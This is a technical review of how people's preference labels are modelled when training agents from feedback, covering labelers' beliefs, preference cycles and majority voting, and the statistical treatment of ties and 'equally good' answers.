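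Comparing whole trajectories is a simpler way to avoid the problem. If two trajectories start in the same situation and both run to the end of a deterministic task, their start values are equal and no reward remains to be collected, so regret and return rank them the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for this reason, since simulated labels based on the returns of short clips don't match human judgments. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

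### What if the labeler is wrong about what comes next?

The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) drop that assumption in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their model, people score a clip by its return plus V(end), their own estimate of the reward still to come, and that estimate may be wrong.

In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it making a single move to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it making two moves toward the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip, even though its moves incur twice the penalty. Someone who thinks the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the first. Both people want the same thing, but one may have a false belief about the grid.

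Suppose the left edge is a dead end, and the regret model is fitted on the assumption that the labeler knows this. If the labeler prefers the move to the left, the fitted model will place a reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit two functions to the answers, one for the reward and one for the labeler's estimate of what comes next. The false belief then becomes part of the estimate, and the agent trains only on the reward. The same distinction applies to a chess player who prefers clips in which their side captures the queen, or to someone who prefers Atari clips in which the player hits the ball because that usually leads to points.

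They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated labelers, who had the same goal but different beliefs about the edges. The program recovered nearly the same reward from both. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues used 700 answers for a robotics task, although their networks could generalize between similar situations, while this program had to learn about every cell separately. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same cell, because the labeler's estimate of the future is then the same for both and cancels out.

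The simulated labelers followed the model's formula exactly, and real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy's own analysis shows that their method can also learn the wrong reward if someone judges by regret and has false beliefs about the task. Knox and colleagues had already tried a version of return plus end value on their human data, using the best achievable value in place of people's estimates. The regret model did as well or better with every amount of data. Regret gives the start full weight and Marklund and Van Roy's model gives it none, and the weights Knox and colleagues fitted fall about halfway between the two.

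*SP3O* makes a related change because labelers may not know what the best policy would do. It assumes they only estimate how well the policy they are watching will do from the last frame onward. Under this assumption, if two clips keep a robot at the same average distance from its goal, people should prefer the one in which it is getting closer. The experiments did not test the assumption on people.

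### What the labeler thinks the agent can do

Even someone who understands the task perfectly may misjudge the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the cliff. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a car that drives badly may fall off.

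They reduce this to a choice between a safe action that earns a reward of 0 and a risky one that leads to a second choice, between winning and losing the same amount. The labeler sees only the first step. The risky clip is better if the agent will later pick the winning option more than half the time, and the safe clip is better if it will pick that option less than half the time. The two clips and the task score don't determine which label is right, because that depends on the later choices of an agent that is still in training.

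In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the labeler judges each action by what would follow if the agent behaved as the labeler imagines. The ideal belief about the agent's behavior is the one whose labels produce the best agent that training on those clips can achieve, though that agent may be far from perfect. They prove that, in a simple setting with error-free labels on single steps, misjudging an action's value by δ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ.

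They also trained agents in a simulated grid with cliffs. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and a simulated labeler assumed a value for that share, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the agents' average returns.

| Random moves the labeler assumed | Agent: 0% random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
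| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the labeler's belief about their skill was correct, but the agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the labeler assumed it was perfect. Underestimating a perfect agent reduced returns more than overestimating a clumsy one. These results come from a single small grid, though, and returns didn't fall steadily as the belief got further from the truth.

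The team tested whether real people's beliefs affect their labels by showing 259 people 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. All the driving was legal. In each pair, one car saved time by doing something that would be dangerous if done badly, such as overtaking a slow car, and the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, a third of the participants had watched the car drive well, a third had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched nothing. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the team analysed 46 people from each group.

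People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in random pairs of one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

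The result supports the idea that beliefs about an agent affect labels, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers analysed only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, which could have distorted the comparison if the videos changed how confident people felt. The crash may also have made danger more vivid without changing anyone's opinion of the car, though people who saw it wrote more negative comments when asked what the car still needed to learn. The researchers did not train an agent on the human labels, so the study doesn't show which group's labels were better.

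### Telling goals, beliefs and mistakes apart

These accounts show that preferring the lower-scoring clip can be reasonable, but we can also use them to justify labels that are mistakes. Suppose a person prefers a clip with a return of 1 to a clip with a return of 3. We can always say that they expected the first clip's ending to lead to at least 2 more in later return than the second's, or that they cared about something the task score ignores. If we allow a new explanation for every label, no label can count as a mistake.

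We can test an explanation for one label by checking whether it fits the person's other labels. If the person values the first clip's ending at least 2 more than the second's, they should also prefer that ending when two other clips have equal returns and finish in the same two situations. If they consistently choose the other ending, no fixed estimate of the future can explain both answers. Explanations based on goals can be tested the same way. If someone cares about smooth movement, a reward fitted to half of their answers should predict the other half.

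Researchers could separate the explanations further by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | Different goal | Different belief about what comes next | Random slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again | Same choice | Same choice | Usually the other choice |
| Compare new clips that share a start and an end | Often still goes against the score | Follows the score | Usually follows the score |
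| Show what the agent really does next | Same choice | Choice may change | Changes no more than if the pair is simply shown again |

Clips with the same start and end are easy to find on a grid but rare for a robot with many joints, so letting both clips run to the end of the task may be more practical. Matching the endings also doesn't remove labelers' beliefs about risks taken during the clip. For example, two cars may end up side by side after one overtook on a bend, and a labeler may reasonably doubt that the agent could repeat the move.

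None of these checks identifies people who consistently misread what they see, as OpenAI's labelers did with the grasping robot. A reward fitted to half of their labels would probably have predicted the rest. Finding such errors requires a better view of the same behaviour, such as a second camera angle. If labelers change their answers when they can see more clearly, their original labels were wrong by their own standards, whatever the task score.

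The same checks could help explain Metcalf's results for standing, where people increasingly agreed with one another but often disagreed with the oracle. They may have preferred postures that looked easier to hold. If so, watching the figure for a few more seconds should have changed some of their answers. If they had a different idea of good standing, the extra seconds should have made little difference, and the agent's task score would be low partly because it measured a goal the labelers didn't share.

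## Do people's choices fit a single ranking?

A reward model gives every clip a return, which puts all the clips in a single order. If A has a higher return than B and B has a higher return than C, A has a higher return than C. But a person may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the preferred clip always has the higher return. No reward function can generate this cycle under that definition. Knox's regret model can't either, because it also gives each clip a single number.

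### How often does noise alone produce a cycle?

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Since people sometimes answer the same question differently, researchers usually define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, gives three versions of the condition:

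- Weak stochastic transitivity requires people to choose A over C at least 50% of the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the lower of the other two figures.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the higher of the two.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong version, because the odds multiply along the chain. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, both odds are 4 to 1. The odds of A beating C are then 16 to 1, or a 94% chance.

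Even so, single answers to these three questions will sometimes form a cycle. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.06, or about 3.8%. The opposite cycle, which requires two unlikely answers and one likely one, also has a chance of about 3.8%. So about 7.5% of such triples form a cycle even though the labelers' preferences fit a single ranking perfectly.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C under Bradley–Terry | Triples that form a cycle |
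|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 70% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 94% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Purely random answers produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three answers are cycles. A cycle rate of 15% would therefore be unremarkable for clips of similar quality but surprising for clips that people can easily tell apart. Under Bradley–Terry, the two possible directions of a cycle are always equally likely, so if one is clearly more common, the model doesn't fully describe people's choices.

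### Counting cycles

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a standard measure in 1940. They called a cycle of three a circular triad and compared the number of triads, T, with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

This is the coefficient of consistence. It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. For an odd number of items n, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24, and for an even number it is n(n² − 4)/24. There is no need to check every triple, because T depends only on how many comparisons each item wins. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) gives the formula, in which w is an item's number of wins:

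T = n(n² − 1)/24 − ½ Σ (w − (n − 1)/2)²

Suppose a labeler compares five clips in all ten possible pairs and follows the order A, B, C, D, E except for one answer. The table shows what happens when the exception is C over A and when it is E over A.

| | Exception: C over A | Exception: E over A |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for A, B, C, D, E | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Circular triads | 1 | 3 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 0.8 | 0.4 |

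A single answer that contradicts the ranking creates three times as many cycles when the two clips are far apart in the order as when they are closer together. When they are far apart, three of the ten triples are cycles, slightly more than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses, even though nine of the ten answers fit the ranking.

The coefficient also needs to be compared with the value that random choices would give. In Kendall and Babington Smith's example, a dog chose between six foods, and its choices contained five circular triads, exactly the number that random choices would produce on average. The coefficient was 0.375, which *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a manual page for statistical software, labels "moderate consistency".

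### One person who switches criteria

Noise produces cycles in both directions, but a sensible rule can produce the same cycle every time. Suppose three clips show a robot arm reaching past an obstacle:

| Clip | Gap between arm and obstacle | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm | 4 seconds |
| B | 3 cm | 5 seconds |
| C | 4 cm | 6 seconds |

The labeler cares most about safety but can't reliably see a difference of 1 cm in the video. When two gaps differ by only that much, they choose the faster clip. They therefore choose A over B and B over C. But the difference between A and C is 2 cm, which they can see, so they choose C over A.

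Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and noted that it is especially appealing when information about the most important criterion is unreliable. Robot videos fit that description. *FARPLS* (2024), which presents a system for labeling robot trajectories, studied how people compared clips of an arm moving cans. The labelers considered 11 features related to safety, efficiency and the quality of the movement, and were often unsure how much each one mattered. One labeler missed a minor collision between a can and the table.

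Tversky designed two experiments to produce cycles. In the first, students chose between five gambles, two at a time. The prize fell from $5.00 for gamble a to $4.00 for gamble e, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The students saw each chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. After a preliminary session, Tversky selected the 8 of 18 students who seemed likely to make cyclical choices and showed them every pair 20 times over five weeks.

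Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another explained that they chose the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances were far apart. When Tversky or his assistants explained transitivity to the students, the students were almost certain that their own choices had been transitive.

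In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intelligence, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected only students who seemed to follow the lexicographic semiorder, this time 15 of 36, and adjusted the applicants' scores for each student based on the size of the differences that student tended to ignore. Their choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in 30.7% of triples, compared with 19.9% expected from noisy answers by people with transitive preferences and 30.2% expected under the lexicographic semiorder.

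Tversky also proved that people can form cycles even when they use all the information they have. Suppose someone compares two options one criterion at a time, gives each difference a weight and adds up the results. With three or more criteria, their choices are sure to be transitive only if the weight of each difference is proportional to its size. A labeler who gives large differences in safety more than proportional weight will therefore form a cycle over some set of clips. Tversky expected people to compare options this way when they see the options criterion by criterion, and to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time. By that reasoning, playing two videos side by side may encourage cycles more than playing them in turn.

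### Can changing preferences explain the cycles?

In the main reply, *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a person's choices can look cyclic even if she has a consistent ranking at every moment, because the ranking can change over time. Their example is an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. Each day she ranks the three places by distance, which can't produce a cycle. Over many weeks, however, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

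This explanation can't account for every pattern. Someone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. So the chance of choosing C over A can't exceed the chance of choosing B over A plus the chance of choosing C over B. If someone chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, they can choose C over A at most 20% of the time. If they chose C over A 30% of the time, their choices would still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but couldn't come from any mixture of consistent rankings.

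When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six exceeded the limit, but only one by more than sampling error could explain. The result for the student who chose a over e only 15% of the time was not significant (p = 0.34). The team then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 sets of answers failed the test significantly, both from the same student. With a 5% threshold, we would expect two or three failures by chance.

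They also found that counting cycles was a poor guide to whether someone's choices fit a mixture of rankings. One student's answers formed cycles in 49 of 200 triples, about the same rate as random answers, yet fitted a mixture perfectly. The test is also permissive, since someone who answers at random passes it. The results show only that transitive preferences could have produced most of the data.

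Later evidence suggests that some cycles reflect real preferences rather than random variation. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery tends to pay more than the next, and the last tends to pay more than the first. For some sets, a cycle was the most common pattern of preferences, even after allowing for transitive preferences with random variation. Like Tversky's gambles, these lotteries were built to produce cycles, so they are weak evidence of how often cycles occur among ordinary clips.

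The dispute matters less for reward modeling than for psychology. A labeler who judges by speed one day and by safety the next may be rational, but if their choices form a cycle, no single set of returns can fit all of them.

### Majority votes over people who disagree

The same thing can happen when several people each have one fixed ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Suppose three labelers rank three clips:

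| Labeler | Cares most about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | A | B | C |
| 2 | Smoothness | B | C | A |
| 3 | Safety | C | A | B |

If labelers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labelers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, the two-to-one majorities form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar example to show that averaging transitive preferences can produce intransitive ones.

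Collecting more votes removes cycles caused by noise, but not the cycles described here. If Metcalf and colleagues' 50 labelers had divided into three equal groups with these rankings, the majority answers would still have formed a cycle. High inter-rater agreement doesn't rule out cycles either, since every labeler might follow the same rule as the one who couldn't see differences of 1 cm.

Majority cycles require a particular kind of disagreement. Three people ranking three clips at random would produce a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases (5.6%). *Carrot and Stick* (2024) found no cycles in a selected part of a dataset of people's sushi rankings, but only 69% of the triples satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model requires. So a single ranking can match every majority while the model still mispredicts the size of some majorities.

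### How often do comparisons of clips form cycles?

No published study appears to report how often people's choices form cycles when they compare clips of robots, games or driving. *FARPLS* came close. It had 42 people each judge 105 pairs drawn from 30 robot trajectories, then judge 10 of those pairs again. The repeated pairs measure self-consistency, which Metcalf's study did not. People using an ordinary interface repeated their answer 79% of the time, compared with 89% for people using one that highlighted important features and moments.

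The 21 people with the ordinary interface saw randomly chosen pairs. On average, each would have judged all three pairs in about 56 triples, which is enough to estimate a cycle rate for the group. But *FARPLS* measures consistency only from the repeated pairs. They would have been a useful baseline for that rate, because they show how much people's answers vary when the clips stay the same.

Most training data is less suitable for testing this, because a labeler rarely judges all three pairs in a triple. Some methods also assume transitivity to save labels. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) arranges trajectories in ranked lists and infers the comparisons that nobody made, so a cycle can't appear in its data. According to the paper, real preferences may violate transitivity even when the labels contain no noise.

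The available rates come from other kinds of comparison. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people compared search results, and over 90% of triples were transitive after the researchers combined several people's answers. When people could call two results equal, the figure was 75%. Most of the difference came from ties. When A tied with B and B tied with C, people called A and C equal only 32% of the time. In *Wavelet-Based Fast Decoding of 360-Degree Videos* (2022), people compared video playback, and their choices were considerably less consistent for picture quality than for speed. These results suggest that the rate for clips of behaviour will depend on the question and the answers allowed, but we can't work out the rate from them.

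### What a reward model does with a cycle

If the three labelers above judge every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three clips the same return. It predicts a 50% split on every pair, although the real split is always two to one.

The result is stranger when the groups differ in size. Suppose 40% of labelers have the first ranking, 35% the second and 25% the third, and every pair gets the same number of labels.

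| Pair | Labelers' choice | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 65% choose A | 48% choose A |
| B or C | 75% choose B | 58% choose B |
| C or A | 60% choose C | 43% choose C |

With equal numbers of labels, the model ranks clips by their total share of wins. B ranks slightly above A, with a return about 0.07 higher, because it beats C by so much. An agent that can choose freely between the three behaviours will then always choose B, although 65% of the labelers prefer A.

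The order can also depend on how often people compare each pair. If the three groups are the same size but A and B are compared three times as often as the other pairs, A gets the highest return, even though two thirds of labelers prefer C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) argues more generally that the more cycles there are, the more a ranking depends on the method used to resolve them.

A reward model can still be useful when preferences among three good clips form a cycle, because everyone may still agree that all three are better than a clip in which the robot drops the can. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which is about language models, divides preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that forms cycles. It compares preferences to the board game Stratego, in which higher ranks generally beat lower ones, but a mine destroys the highest-ranking piece and a low-ranking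 miner can defuse the mine.

### Training a policy to beat its rivals

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) do without a single score in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They look for a minimax winner, a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. When there is a cycle, this policy has to mix behaviours. In the example with unequal groups, it chooses A 50% of the time, C 30%, and B, the reward model's favourite, only 20%. It then wins exactly as often as it loses against any one of the three clips.

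Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization, finds such a policy by comparing an agent with itself. A labeler compares each new trajectory with a store of the agent's recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100. The share of comparisons the new trajectory wins becomes its reward, divided equally among its steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. If the agent starts to favour A, C becomes more rewarding because it beats A. As the agent shifts to C, B becomes more rewarding because it beats C. The policy may keep moving around the cycle, but Swamy and colleagues prove that its average over training approaches the minimax winner.

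They first tested this on three simulated groups of labelers with different rankings of three options. Across a range of group sizes, the self-play agent learned almost exactly the right mixture, while an agent with a reward model usually settled on one option.

They then created a cycle of preferences for a simulated four-legged robot walking on a flat surface. Each direction lost to the directions up to 45 degrees ahead of it, so no direction was best. Within a given slice of the circle, it was better to end up further from the centre. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles at a distance from the centre. This is roughly what the minimax winner should do on average, though the researchers couldn't calculate the exact answer for comparison.

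Self-play also worked when the preferences had no cycle. On standard simulated robotics tasks with an oracle labeler, it learned at least as well as a reward model. But when the researchers reversed some of the oracle's answers at random, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out random error across many labels, which self-play had no way to do.

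All of these preferences came from programs. Comparing every new trajectory with at least ten others would take far more answers than people could give. Swamy and colleagues suggest training a model on human labels to predict the winner of each pair without scoring the clips separately, but they didn't test this.

A minimax winner may also be the wrong goal if the cycle comes from differences too small for a labeler to see. With the person who couldn't distinguish gaps of 1 cm, the agent would choose each of the three clips a third of the time, including the one that passes closest to the obstacle. *Listwise Reward Estimation* suggests collecting preferences on several dimensions and ranking the trajectories separately on each. Comparing safety directly would at least keep the labeler's interest in speed from deciding between clips whose gaps look the same.

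## What should be done when people answer "equally good" or "can't tell"?

Much of the intransitivity in people's comparisons of search results came from ties, so removing the option to call two results equal would make such data look more consistent. But people who saw no difference, or didn't understand what they saw, would then have to pick a winner. Researchers therefore have to decide which answers to allow besides choosing one of the two clips, and what to do with those answers when fitting the reward model.

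### Two answers with different meanings

Christiano and colleagues had labelers choose a clip with the left or right arrow key, or press the up arrow for "tie" or the down arrow for "can't tell". They asked labelers to answer "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on or found it hard to evaluate.

One of the tasks, balancing a pendulum on a cart, shows the difference between the two answers. The researchers told labelers to expect many ties when the pendulum had fallen and many can't-tell answers when it was off the side of the screen. A labeler can see that two fallen pendulums are equally bad. But a pendulum off the screen could be upright or fallen, so one clip may be much better than the other without the labeler knowing which.

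The program recorded an "equally good" answer by setting both μ(A) and μ(B) to ½ in the loss formula, and it left "can't tell" pairs out of the data.

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, blur the distinction between "equally good" and "can't tell". Their labels run from 0 to 1, and they describe the midpoint, 0.5, in one place as a person who cannot judge between the clips and in another as two clips that are not different. With real labelers, a 0.5 would not show whether both pendulums had fallen or the labeler couldn't see them.

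Their own labels came from a program, which had a different problem with near-ties. It set each label from the winning clip's return alone, on a scale from the low end of all returns to the high end. If the left clip was at 95% of that scale and the right clip at 94%, the label was 0.975 for the left. The Bradley–Terry model fits that label best with a difference in return of 3.7. If the clips were at 10% and 0%, the label was 0.55 and the best difference was 0.2. Two excellent, nearly equal clips therefore got a far more decisive label than two poor clips that were ten times as far apart.

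"Tie" also needs a clear definition, because two trajectories can look different and still be equally bad, like a pendulum that has fallen to the left and one that has fallen to the right. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), an AI model compared videos of robots and was told to declare a tie only when both showed the same level of task completion. This definition is more precise, but two completed runs would tie even if one was clumsy. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had people compare policies on real robot arms. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same score for progress but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently.

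### What a half-half label does to the reward

Write Δ for the difference in return that the reward model currently gives, R(A) − R(B), and σ(Δ) for the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers A. With ½ in both places, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

The slope of the loss determines how hard the fitting procedure pushes the two returns together or apart:

d(loss)/dΔ = −½ [1 − σ(Δ)] + ½ σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − ½

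The slope is zero only when σ(Δ) is ½, so the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal. The minimum loss is log 2, or about 0.69, because the best prediction for a label split evenly between the two answers is 50%.

| Lead of clip A in return | Loss for a tie | Slope if the label is A | Slope for a tie | Slope if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
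| 3 | 1.55 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.51 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

A negative slope means that fitting increases A's lead, and a positive slope means that fitting reduces it. The slope for a tie is always halfway between the slopes for a vote for A and a vote for B, because a half-half label counts as half a vote for each clip. Two ties therefore have the same effect as one vote for A and one for B. So a pair that 50 people all called equal has the same effect on the reward model as a pair that split them 25 to 25, even though the split may reflect disagreement about what the task is.

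Ties are useful only alongside other labels. If every label were a tie, a reward model that gave the same reward to every step would fit the data perfectly, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Christiano and colleagues' oracle labeler called a tie whenever two clips had the same score. This was fairly common in Atari games where points are rare, because both clips often earned nothing. They report that ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that they give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. For example, a tie between two scoreless clips discourages the model from assigning a high reward to something irrelevant in one of them.

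### Forcing a choice or dropping the tie

Many interfaces don't offer a tie option. If people who see no difference pick at random, their choices have the same average effect as labels that split the preference evenly, but with more noise. Suppose ten people compare two equally good clips. If they all answer "tie", the best-fitting difference in return is 0. If they all pick at random, the split will be 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time, and a 7-to-3 split implies a difference of 0.85.

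People who are forced to choose may not pick at random, though, because they could have a real preference that is too weak for them to report. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found something similar with a language model that graded answers. The model used only about 20 different scores, so many answers tied. On 3,662 tied pairs where a reference standard rated one answer higher, the model almost always picked a winner when it compared the two answers directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time. This shows that a tie can come from a coarse scale rather than from equal quality, but it doesn't show that people's ties hide as much information.

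Forcing a choice can also introduce a bias unrelated to the clips' quality. If the program randomizes which clip appears on the left, a labeler who always presses the left key when unsure adds only noise. But a labeler who picks the clip with more movement when unsure will train the reward model to give movement a higher reward.

Other researchers let people answer "tie" and then drop those answers. Suppose 100 people compare two clips, and 90 call them equal, 7 choose A and 3 choose B. If each tie counts as half a vote for each clip, A gets 52% and the best-fitting difference in return is 0.08. If the researchers drop the ties, A gets 70% and the difference is 0.85. If all 100 people answer "tie", dropping their answers leaves no evidence about the pair, and the reward model can give the clips very different returns without penalty.

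*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared counting ties with dropping them in people's votes on chatbots. Dropping ties increased the estimated margins between chatbots, which made it look easier to tell which of two was better. However, closely matched chatbots still needed thousands of votes with either method.

### Giving ties their own probability

A more direct approach is to predict three outcomes instead of two. Write a for exp(R(A)) and b for exp(R(B)), which statisticians call the strengths of the two clips. The Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A is then a / (a + b). In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a parameter θ, which is at least 1:

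P(A preferred) = a / (a + θb)

P(B preferred) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)]

In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed an alternative with a parameter ν, which is at least 0:

P(A preferred) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B preferred) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Larger values of θ and ν make ties more likely. When θ = 1 or ν = 0, the corresponding model gives ties zero probability and reduces to Bradley–Terry.

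Suppose θ is 2 and ν is 1, so that a third of comparisons between equal clips are ties in both models. Let clip A be four times as strong as clip B, with a equal to 4 and b equal to 1. Rao and Kupper's model gives A a probability of 4/6 and B a probability of 1/9, which leaves 2/9 for a tie. In Davidson's model the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2, so the probabilities are 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for a tie. The last two columns of the table show the strength estimates an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would produce from these answers.

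| True strengths and model | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Fitted strengths, ties as half-votes | Fitted strengths, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, either model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 to 1, Rao–Kupper | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 3.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 4 to 1, Davidson | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 2.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Counting a tie as half a vote for each trajectory makes the difference between them look too small under both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's. Dropping ties gives the right ratio of strengths under Davidson's model, because the remaining answers fit Bradley–Terry exactly, but it exaggerates the difference under Rao and Kupper's. The right way to handle ties therefore depends on how people decide to call a tie, which researchers can learn only if they record the ties.

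Pairs of clips that differ greatly in quality are a good test between the two models. If A is 100 times as strong as B, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties in 1.5% of comparisons and Davidson's predicts 9%. However, careless labelers might sometimes press "tie" on easy pairs, which would look like support for Davidson's model.

Kovuru and Jannu (2026) count ties as half-wins in *CoArena*, a system for ranking AI agents that operate a computer. They recommend a tie parameter only when ties are frequent enough to estimate it.

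### The "About Equal" option

Robotics researchers use Rao and Kupper's model in another form. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let people answer "About Equal" and introduced a minimum perceivable difference, δ:

P(A preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))]

This is the same as Rao and Kupper's formula with δ = log θ. In one interpretation, a labeler perceives the difference in return with some random error. They choose A if the perceived difference is more than δ in A's favour, B if it is more than δ in B's favour, and "About Equal" otherwise.

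| Lead of clip A in return, with δ = 1 | A preferred | About Equal | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The model predicts that people will pick a winner more than half the time even when the clips are exactly equal, so δ isn't a strict limit on what people can see, despite its name. But offering "About Equal" does prevent many mistakes. When A leads by 1, an ordinary Bradley–Terry labeler picks the wrong clip 27% of the time, compared with 12% for a labeler who has that option.

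Bıyık and colleagues tested the option on four simulated tasks: controlling a simple mathematical system, driving a car, throwing an object into a basket and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they simulated 100 people with different goals. The option reduced the number of wrong answers in every task, and the program generally learned people's goals faster.

Fewer mistakes could explain the faster learning even if the ties themselves were not useful. To check this, the team reran the simulations and compared a program that learned from "About Equal" answers with one that discarded them. Learning from these answers improved the results for driving, throwing and reaching, but made very little difference for the mathematical system. This is fairly direct evidence that dropping ties can waste information.

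People will also differ in how readily they call two clips equal. In further simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave each simulated person a random δ between 0 and 2 and didn't reveal it to the program. The program did worse than when it knew each δ, but better than with forced choices.

The "About Equal" option also corrected a flaw in one common method of choosing questions. The method selects the pair of clips whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. When people must pick one of the two clips, it rates identical clips highest because every candidate reward predicts a 50% split, even though the answer can't reveal anything. When people can also answer "About Equal", identical clips no longer get the highest rating.

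These simulated people followed the formula exactly, so the results don't show whether real people do. When the team recruited real participants, it required them to choose one clip from each pair and asked separately whether they could tell the clips apart. For several pairs, participants said they couldn't.

### Does leaving out ties bias the reward?

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that forced choices make differences in reward look smaller than they are. They assume that people's judgments follow Rao and Kupper's model and that people forced to break a tie choose at random. If the true difference in return is Δ, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model then learns

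Δ_learned = Δ + log { [2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−Δ)] / [1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ)] }

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the difference. Its size can't exceed log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5. In the example with 4-to-1 strengths, it reduces the ratio to 3.5 to 1, exactly as half-votes do, because a random choice gives each clip half a vote on average. The half-half labels in the 2017 method therefore shrink differences in the same way, though with less noise.

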